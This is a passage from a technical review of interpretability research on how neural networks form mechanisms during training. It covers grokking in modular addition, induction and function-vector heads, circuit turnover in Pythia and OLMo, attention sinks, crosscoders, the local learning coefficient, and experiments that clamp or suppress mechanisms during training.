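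After Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a single circle, this formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits of the network with fixed attention, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. One circle gave only 32.8% accuracy because it failed on pairs of inputs nearly opposite each other on the circle, but three circles together gave 91.4%.

Restricted and excluded loss would probably not distinguish the two algorithms. The Pizza's extra factor averages about 0.64 over all differences between a and b, so the waves that restricted loss keeps would be strong in both networks. A falling restricted loss shows that a network increasingly uses the chosen frequencies, but further tests are needed to show how it combines them. Zhong and colleagues test whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b, which it does only for the Pizza.

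How different the algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network picks the number that the sets have in common. Some networks may not use Fourier circles at all. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a model with 16-dimensional embeddings did not form the expected circle. That study trained at least ten seeds for every claim, which eliminated three effects that had looked convincing in single runs.

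### Forecasting the jump

Later researchers have looked for signals of the transition that they can measure without first working out how the network does the task. One candidate is the total size of the weights, though *ILDR* (2026) notes that it often changes only at the transition or afterwards. In Nanda and colleagues' main run it fell much earlier, but too smoothly to show when the transition would happen.

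Other signals appear a measurable time before generalisation. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which the loss surface became 10 to 1,000 times more curved at right angles to the main path of training. This began 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Suppressing movement in those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not speed it up. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses the structure of the gradients to separate runs that will grok from runs that will not, about 100 to 200 epochs ahead. This comparison matters because a signal that appears before every success could also appear in runs that never succeed.

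Predicting when a transition will happen is harder than recognising that one is near. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fits its constants at one combination of learning rate and weight decay, then predicts the delay for 46 other runs, including different settings, another architecture and other prime moduli. The delays in these runs differ by a factor of up to 43.5. Repeating the original setting with new seeds changes the grokking time by about 20%, which limits the accuracy of any formula based only on the settings.

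*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to forecast emergence in individual seeds, using a test fixed in advance. One of its indicators, which needed no labels, failed when the researchers tried to confirm it. Forecasts should be tested this way because, with enough candidate signals, some will precede emergence by chance in the runs used to find them.

### From small tables to language models

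Grokking in the strict sense requires a training set that the network can memorise. Nanda and colleagues demonstrated this by training a two-layer transformer to continue repeated sequences of random tokens, the task that induction heads solve. With new sequences at every step, training and test loss dropped abruptly and at the same time. With only 512 sequences, the network memorised them first and generalised later. Limited data therefore caused the delay but was not necessary for the abrupt improvement.

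In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also induced delayed generalisation in networks trained on images, text and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the size of the initial weights was enough to control the delay. The delay that Power and colleagues observed therefore reflects how they trained their networks as well as the difficulty of the task.

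Language models see far more text than they can memorise, so researchers have to define the delay differently. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) divides grammar questions into one set that stands in for the training data and another that stands in for new data. It then finds the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches 80% on each set and subtracts:

$$\Delta t = t_{\text{val}} - t_{\text{train}}$$

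With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the true delay may be up to 100 steps shorter or longer than Δt. The comparison also depends on how well the first set represents what the model has memorised, which is much harder to establish for a large text collection than for a table of 12,769 sums.

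## When circuits form in language-model pretraining, and how their parts change

Modular addition is a single task with a known mechanism, whereas a language model learns thousands of things in one run, often at once. Researchers understand how it does only a few of them. The mechanism whose time of formation they have measured most often is the induction head, which continues "A B ... A" with B.

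### The induction-head window

Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads formed in a short window, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in models of very different sizes. They measured in-context learning by comparing the average loss late and early in a text:

$$s = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

L₅₀₀ is the loss on the 500th token and L₅₀ the loss on the 50th. In the same window, the gap between them grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, then barely changed for the rest of training. With a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The small bump in the loss curve also appeared then, and the models' losses on individual tokens began to change in a different direction. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such transition.

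The ablation evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning is strong only for small models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues rated it as medium for small models with MLPs and had no ablation evidence for large models. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier, in-context learning also improved earlier, which is better evidence than the two changes happening at the same time in training.

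### Function-vector heads

Some in-context learning requires more than copying. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the answer is "small", but "big" has not appeared earlier, so an induction head has nothing to copy. *Function-vector heads* help by outputting a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, in this case giving the opposite. To find them, researchers take a head's average output on such prompts, insert it into a prompt whose example answers are scrambled, and check whether the right answer becomes more likely.

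Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models. Their ablations showed that accuracy on prompts with a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. The earlier ablations measured a different ability, so the two results don't directly conflict. Olsson and colleagues' score captures any benefit from earlier text, including repeated names and phrases, where induction heads are most useful. But the newer result undermines using that score as evidence about how models learn a new task from examples, which is what many people mean by in-context learning.

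Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, a precursor of few-shot learning forms in the early window, and the mechanism that eventually drives it forms later. The heads' change of role also complicates ablations at early checkpoints, because removing the heads that later become function-vector heads would remove some working induction heads.

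### Four tasks across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for whole circuits instead of one kind of head, using four tasks that even small models can learn.

| Task | Prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |
| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he |
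| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 |
| Agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are |

They searched for a circuit at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The parts of a circuit are attention heads, MLPs and *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. Each prompt has a corrupted version that calls for a different answer (for example, Mary gives the drink). Replacing every edge's activation in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

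$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\Big|_{k/m}$$

The first factor is the difference between component u's outputs on the corrupted and original prompts. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of component v, averaged over m points between the two prompts. The program then kept the highest-scoring edges and looked for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carried corrupted activations. This criterion means little at early checkpoints if the model can hardly do the task, because 80% of its performance is then close to nothing and almost any set of edges will qualify.

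In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which make the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the indirect-object task. In the 160-million-parameter model, this period includes the dip that Dahiya and Blondin found, when the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

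Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are responsible for the new abilities. The timing is consistent with this, and patching confirmed that the heads matter in the circuits. However, the heads form "as or just before" performance improves, so they may not have formed before the improvement, and other parts of the model may have changed in the same interval.

On each task, increasing model size beyond a certain point did not speed up learning. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how fast the necessary heads can form. They did not search for circuits in the two largest models because of the compute required, so they could not check whether the heads formed late in those models.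 Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models learn earlier is consistent with this, because their largest model had 410 million parameters.

### The same algorithm with different heads

In the 160-million-parameter model, the heads that performed a function early in training often no longer performed it at the end. One head in layer 4 began to act as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout this replacement of parts, which is called *turnover*.

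To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model does the indirect-object task. It takes three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads, detect that John has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name-movers away from John.
3. Name-mover heads copy Mary to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

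For each step, they ablated the heads involved and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed to that step. They chose the heads again at each checkpoint, so the ratio could stay high even when new heads took over. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no dramatic shifts in any model they tested.

This is good evidence that the main route persisted as its parts changed. It does not rule out other routes, since a ratio of 50% is consistent with another mechanism of similar size. The test also covers only one task, and only checkpoints where all the types of head were already present.

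Circuits in larger models were more stable and contained more components. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit components ranged from 0.60 for pronouns to 0.90 for the greater-than task. The pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training, although the prompts are easy and performance had levelled off.

### How much of an induction circuit survives

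Xu measured the overlap between the first induction heads and the final ones as a Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

These values come from small sets, since the final circuits have only three or four heads. In Pythia 1B, the counts imply that five heads passed the test early and three at the end, with two in both sets, for an overlap of 2/6. If one more early head had remained in the final set, the overlap would have been about 3/5. The overlap also varied between 0.2 and 0.5 with selectivity thresholds from 30 to 100. The exact fraction is therefore uncertain, but the turnover does not depend on one threshold.

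OLMo 1B's overlap was low for a different reason, as it gained heads and lost none. Xu dates its first circuit to about 10 billion tokens, but this is doubtful, because Xu also reports that one of the three final heads had passed the test by 2 billion tokens and two had by 10 billion. An overlap of one third fits the 2-billion-token checkpoint. That is the first checkpoint available, so the first induction head may have formed earlier still.

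A head that stops attending in the induction pattern can still contribute to induction. In OLMoE, one such head became an attention sink, putting most of its weight on the first token of the text, and removing it at the end of training lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Another became a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. The intact model got only about 4 to 5% of the sequences right, and removing this second head lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, even though its selectivity for the induction pattern had fallen from 156 to 1. Xu concludes that a head's new role determines whether it still matters. This is plausible and fits the three Pythia heads that lost the induction pattern, which all became sinks and stopped contributing. But only OLMoE had heads that changed from induction to duplicate detection, and there was only one training run.

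Xu's own data narrow the date of the first induction head in Pythia 1B to between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, which agrees well with the date from Tigges and colleagues. In the main comparison, no head passed the threshold of 50 at 1.1 billion tokens, and several did at the next checkpoint, 6.3 billion. In a separate check of the noise in the selectivity scores, Xu found a head with a score of 125 at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens).

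Xu also looked for a signal that appears before the attention pattern. The *participation ratio* estimates how many directions a head's outputs use across different inputs. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, it rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, before the head had any selectivity for the induction pattern. The ratio also rose first in all ten final induction heads tested in the three models, but it would be a weak predictor because it also rises in heads that go on to do other things.

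### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token when they have little to retrieve, a pattern called an attention sink. Xu counted these sinks at the same checkpoints and found that they became common much later than induction heads in two of the three models.

| Model | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks | Ratio of the two dates |
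|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion | 11.5 |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 419 billion | 21 |

Each date is the first tested checkpoint past the threshold. In OLMo 1B, the induction heads formed between 10 and 23 billion tokens and the sinks reached half of all heads between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio is between 5 and 26. OLMoE's induction heads had already formed by its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so that date is only an upper bound. Its sinks reached half of all heads between 104 and 419 billion tokens, so the ratio is at least 5 and could be much larger than 21.

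The delay also depends on how many heads must have sinks before sinks count as having formed. If 10% is enough, OLMoE reaches that level by 41 billion tokens, only twice as many as it needed for induction heads. In Pythia 1B, sinks pass 10% at the same checkpoint where induction heads appear, but don't reach half of heads until the end of the run. Induction heads fairly clearly came first in OLMo 1B, which had no sinks at 23 billion tokens. For the other two models, it is safer to say only that sinks kept spreading long after induction heads had formed.

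Heads that became attention sinks hardly ever stopped being sinks, and none did in Pythia 1B or OLMoE. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. They first appeared in the middle of the network and spread outwards, reaching OLMoE's third layer only after 2.5 trillion training tokens. No sinks appeared in the first two layers at any checkpoint.

Sinks spread suddenly in OLMo 1B and gradually in OLMoE. Xu attributes this difference to architecture because, in Xu's account, both models were trained on the same text collection, DCLM. But Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) report in *Crosscoding Through Time* that OLMo 1B was trained on a different collection, Dolma. If they are right, the difference could also come from the data.

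### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

A model has to learn each fact separately, unlike induction. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied 160 facts in OLMo-7B, using prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". They tested 39 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and the final model at 2.7 trillion. Accuracy first reached 80% at 104 billion tokens for the group of facts whose answers are mostly places, and at 293 billion for those whose answers are people's names. The researchers suggest that names are harder because the training text contains more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to choose from.

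To find the circuits, they used *information flow routes*, which trace the output back through the network and keep only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. They then sorted components by how widely the circuits used them. General components helped predict tokens throughout the sentence, relation-specific components helped predict the answers to one type of question, and answer-specific components helped predict the answer for a single fact.

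| Attention heads | At 20 billion tokens | In the final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-specific | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The model has 1,024 attention heads, so the active share rose from 11% to 41%. General heads were the most stable, and answer-specific heads changed most. The answer-specific heads in the final model had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with those at the previous checkpoint. The two checkpoints are 1.9 trillion tokens apart, so the low similarity does not necessarily mean that the heads changed quickly.

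The definitions probably exaggerate the difference too. A head counts as general if it appears in the circuits for more than 10% of tokens, averaged over all the facts. For the answer-specific role, the average covers only the answer to one fact, so if that answer is one or two tokens long, a head qualifies by appearing in the circuit for just one of them. Small fluctuations can therefore easily move heads in and out of this category. Hakimi and colleagues also traced contributions without ablating the heads, so the heads they counted took part in the computation but may not have been necessary for it. They report that the MLPs were more stable than the heads.

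### Crosscoders

The studies above begin with a task. To follow changes that nobody thought to test for, researchers can instead break activations into *features*, directions that each tend to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. But autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two dictionaries, and nothing indicates which entries correspond.

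A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For an input x and checkpoints θ with activations a^θ, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta$$

The feature strengths f(x) are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own decoder, which turns them back into activations. Training penalises large decoder vectors, so if a feature doesn't help rebuild a checkpoint's activations, its vector for that checkpoint shrinks towards zero. The vector's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

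Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each. Some features, mostly ones that respond to specific tokens, existed before training. Most of the others started to form around step 1,000. Around the same step, existing features turned sharply, almost at right angles to their earlier directions. By then the models had largely learned how often words and pairs of words occur, which explains how the loss could fall so fast before most features existed.

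Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. A feature that starts at step 1,000 can't last much longer than that, because only 21 checkpoints remain. A language model rated the complexity of 100 sampled features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which are active on the second A in a sequence such as "A B … A" and help predict B, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Other studies found that induction heads form much earlier.

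| What the researchers dated | Model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and better in-context learning | several sizes | 2.5–5 billion |
| Induction heads in task circuits | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | soon after 2 billion |
| First head with a strong induction pattern | Pythia 1B | 1.1–2.1 billion |
| Most induction features in one layer | Pythia-6.9B | 21–210 billion |

These dates may well be compatible. One induction head can copy any token, whereas many of the 827 induction features the crosscoder found could be specialised versions that the model added later. Looking at a single layer could also make the features seem to form later than they did. Researchers who report when "induction" forms therefore need to say whether they mean the attention pattern, the ability or these more specific features.

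Ge and colleagues also ablated features to test whether Pythia-160M relied on them for subject-verb agreement, repeated sequences and the indirect-object task. Removing a few dozen features destroyed most of the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored most of it. Features, like heads, can also be replaced during training while the model keeps doing the task. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three different features were the largest contributor at different times.

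### When a feature matters for a task

A feature's decoder length shows that it is present, but not that the model uses it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measure its effect on a task at each checkpoint. They start with how strongly the model prefers the wrong word:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

The feature's *indirect effect* (IE) is the change in m when its strength is set to zero. If the effect is positive, the feature was helping. They then compare the sizes of the effects at three checkpoints:

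$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_c\rvert}{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_1\rvert + \lvert \mathrm{IE}_2\rvert + \lvert \mathrm{IE}_3\rvert}$$

For example, effects of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.14 give scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the feature matters mainly at the third checkpoint. A feature with a negligible effect at every checkpoint could have the same scores, which is why the analysis includes only features with large effects. The formula also drops the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps early and does harm later can look equally important throughout.

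In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. It then stayed level even though the features behind it kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, important features included one for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". A feature that responded to plural nouns for people mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens, and one that responded to prepositions mattered almost only at 286 billion.

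The same researchers found a similar shift in BLOOM, a model trained on many languages. Early in training, it often had separate features for each language. Later, the languages shared more features, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. Many of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were punctuation features.

These results depend on which three checkpoints the researchers choose, and on estimating effects from gradients instead of ablating every feature. People also have to interpret the features by reading the texts that activate them, and they may assign a grammatical category to a feature that only roughly matches it.

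### Matching separate dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven Pythia checkpoints. They then paired features from successive checkpoints if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or above. They counted an unpaired feature from the later checkpoint as a birth and an unpaired feature from the earlier one as a death.

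This lets a feature respond to different inputs as training goes on, which a crosscoder doesn't allow because it gives a feature the same activation strength on a given input at every checkpoint. However, two autoencoders can divide up the same activations in different ways, so some features may seem to appear or disappear only because of the method. Matching the features of two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint would show how often this happens.

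They call features that persist through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 *persistent carriers*, and found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. They then ablated all the carriers across the four layers together and compared the increase in loss with the increase from ablating each of two control groups of similar size. The first control group has features that are also active in many contexts but did not persist as long. The second has narrow features whose activity did not contain that of other features.

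| Features removed | Loss increase, 160M (95% interval) | Loss increase, 410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The evidence that persistence matters is clear for the 410M model but weak for the 160M model, where the intervals for the first two groups overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. But in the 410M model, removing narrow features does more damage than removing broad, less persistent ones, which does not fit the idea that broad features form the model's backbone. The paper also describes the ablation inconsistently, as setting features to zero in one passage and replacing them with their average in another.

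Most of the damage in the 160M model came from removing features that are hard to interpret. Removing the 19 carriers with unclear meanings, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91, although the interval was wide (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which include grammar and discourse features, raised it by 0.001.

Stecher and colleagues conclude that the first 1% of training largely settles which features will be carriers. Of the 51 carriers in the 160M model, 37 were present by step 1,000. The data have no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, so the researchers can count the births in this period but can't tell when they happened or how the rate changed. The definition of a carrier also favours early features, because a feature has to exist by step 40,000 to persist through four checkpoints. The researchers report that all the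 carriers were present by step 1,000 under a stricter rule of six checkpoints out of six, but the rule guarantees this result.

They also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would become carriers. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.80, but only 4 of its 37 highest-ranked features were carriers. Because carriers are rare, this is about nine times better than picking at random, but it is still far from reliable.

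The method did detect one large change in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the number of active features dropped from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000 while the model's loss kept falling. Training the autoencoder ten times longer did not recover the lost features, and the activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions.

### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) requires neither a task nor a dictionary of features. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a checkpoint. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at a local minimum. For small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor,

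$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where λ is the coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the surface is flatter and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A low value therefore means that many changes to the weights hardly matter, and the network is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

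Researchers can't calculate this volume for a real network, so they sample weights w close to the checkpoint w* and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr)$$

where n is the number of training examples and Lₙ the average loss on them. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small transformer with two attention layers. They used plateaus in the curve as boundaries between stages, then examined what the model had learned in each. It first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases, then previous-token heads and finally induction heads.

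The method can flag a period of training worth examining even when the loss curve looks uneventful, but researchers still need probes or ablations to find out what changed. Its estimates can also be wrong, because a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum and the result depends on how far the sampled weights are allowed to move from the checkpoint. If one mechanism becomes simpler while another grows, the two effects can cancel out, and the estimate can stay flat while the network changes.

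## Testing whether a mechanism's formation causes a capability

Researchers who track when an attention head or feature forms during pretraining usually think it matters because it formed at about the time a capability appeared and because removing it from the finished model hurts performance. Even together, these findings don't show that the capability developed because the mechanism formed. To test that, researchers have to change how the mechanism forms during training and see whether the capability changes too.

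### What ablating a finished network leaves open

If removing one head stops a finished model from completing "A B ... A", this shows only that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, as Barez and colleagues point out. The model may have learned the task with a different head and switched later, as happens in turnover. Other parts may also have adapted to the head's output, so that removing it disrupts them even if the head no longer does anything useful. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares such a leftover head to the human tailbone.

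Conversely, ablating a part at the end of training may have no effect because the network needed it while learning the task but no longer needs it. Chen and colleagues cite research in which neurons that respond selectively were necessary only early in training.

### Making a mechanism easier to form

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, because the key at the position of B contains nothing about the A before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with *smeared keys*. As Barez and colleagues describe the change, it builds the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, so one layer is enough for the whole circuit. A mixture of neighbouring keys has this effect:

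$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Suppose s is 0.1, and the query for A has a dot product of 10 with A's original key and 0 with every other key. Position 2, which holds B, then scores 9, and position 1, which holds A, scores 1. After the softmax, position 2 gets about 3,000 times as much weight as position 1, so the head can copy B from there.

With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. Olsson and colleagues had raised a rival explanation, that models learn to combine layers during the transition and so gain several mechanisms at once. The one-layer result weakens this explanation because a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

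However, smeared keys help any mechanism that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, not just induction. A good control would mix in the key from five positions back, which adds similar flexibility without helping the head find B. The experiment also doesn't show whether a deeper model could learn to use context without induction heads, because it made them easier to form and never prevented them.

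Baherwani and colleagues used the same approach on tasks where they knew the right attention pattern, adding a constant to every head's attention scores at the relevant positions. In one task, each output bit depends on eight of sixteen input bits. An ordinary transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the added constant it converged in under 1,000 steps. In another task, the model predicts rows of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With 512 cells per row, the ordinary model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the constant it began to improve after about 100 steps.

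These results show that learning where to attend caused the delay, and that the remaining computation was easy to learn. But the constant attention pattern gives the model most of the solution to that problem, and nobody knows the right pattern for most language tasks.

A less targeted experiment trained 160-million-parameter language models on synthetic sequences before ordinary text. Across four seeds, the models tended to learn in-context repetition earlier but did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. The extra training could have changed any part of the network, so even a clear speed-up would not show which mechanism caused it.

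### Clamping parts of a circuit during training

An induction circuit needs several parts that are of little use alone, which may explain why it appears abruptly. To test this, Singh and colleagues, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, supplied some parts in perfect form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. They did this by *clamping*, which means overwriting selected activations at every training step with the values a perfect part would produce.

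A simplified version of their toy model shows why this should work. Suppose three numbers a, b and c must multiply to 1, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, a initially grows at a rate of only 0.01, because b and c are small. The loss stays on a plateau until all three have grown, then drops quickly. If b and c are clamped at 1, a starts growing at a rate of 0.9, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially with no plateau.

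Their real networks had two attention layers with eight heads each. The input was a sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters, and the network had to answer 0. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise them. At first, it learned only to guess between the two labels shown, with 50% accuracy, but accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%. For the clamping runs, the researchers studied a circuit with a single induction head.

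| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of layer 1's work | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
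| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| The induction head's attention pattern | Copying | Smooth exponential |

From these curves they identify three interacting subcircuits: layer 1 passes on the previous token, the induction head matches its query to the right key, and the head copies the label to the output. The evidence for matching and copying is the most direct. None of these runs leaves layer 1 as the only part to learn, so the table does not show whether layer 1 would develop smoothly by itself.

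The researchers also tested this by changing the data. Adding more classes of character made matching slower to learn but not copying, while adding more labels made copying much slower to learn but not matching. Each change delayed the full circuit, and clamping showed which part caused each delay.

Measurements on saved checkpoints would have missed some of this. When the team inserted a perfect attention pattern into each checkpoint of an ordinary run, the loss still dropped abruptly, although copying develops smoothly when trained alone. In the ordinary run, copying gets little useful training signal until the head attends to the right place, so its progress depends on that of matching. Progress measures have this weakness in general, because they show how a part developed in a given run, which may differ from how it would develop if the other parts were ready.

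The researchers also trained networks in which only one of the eight layer-2 heads was ever active. Every head could learn the task alone, though later than the full network did. In the full network, one head formed first and became the strongest, yet removing it at the end of training lowered accuracy by only one or two points. The capability therefore required an induction head but did not depend on any particular one.

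Clamping can have unintended effects. The layer-1 clamp makes the task slightly easier because it keeps information about the current and previous tokens separate, whereas a real residual stream adds them. Forcing every layer-1 head to attend to the previous token greatly slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. Fixing the weights instead of the activations was even worse. Layer 2 learned much faster when the fixed layer-1 weights came from a network with the same initial weights than when they came from one with a different seed.

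### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

When researchers can't specify a perfect version of a mechanism, they can reward or penalise it during training. Chen and colleagues did this for *syntactic attention structure*, the tendency of some heads in BERT to attend between grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another link it to "builds". They measured this structure by how often the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the right word.

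In ordinary training, this score rose sharply at about the time the loss began a steep drop, which lasted from roughly step 20,000 to step 30,000. Grammatical ability rose soon afterwards, as measured by BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself". To find out whether the order reflected cause and effect, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

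$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here D(i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word i, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added over both directions. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

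| Training | BERT loss | GLUE | BLiMP (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical capabilities to develop. Their results support a weaker claim, because the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' lead over chance on BLiMP. They also say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost. Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar as measured by BLiMP.

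The timing evidence is stronger. When the rise in syntactic attention was moved earlier or later in training, the rise in grammatical ability still came after it. Comparing only finished models would have missed this link, because syntactic attention and BLiMP scores were not significantly correlated across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds. One explanation is that syntactic attention only has to reach a certain level for grammatical ability to develop, and all 25 models may have passed that level.

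Suppressing syntactic attention also caused a separate steep drop in the model's loss at about step 6,000, well before the usual one, and for a while the model predicted words better than the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that treats the text more like an unordered collection of words. If they lifted the penalty before this transition, syntactic attention could still develop, sometimes earlier and more strongly than usual, but if they lifted it well afterwards, the usual sharp rise never came. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models on every measure.

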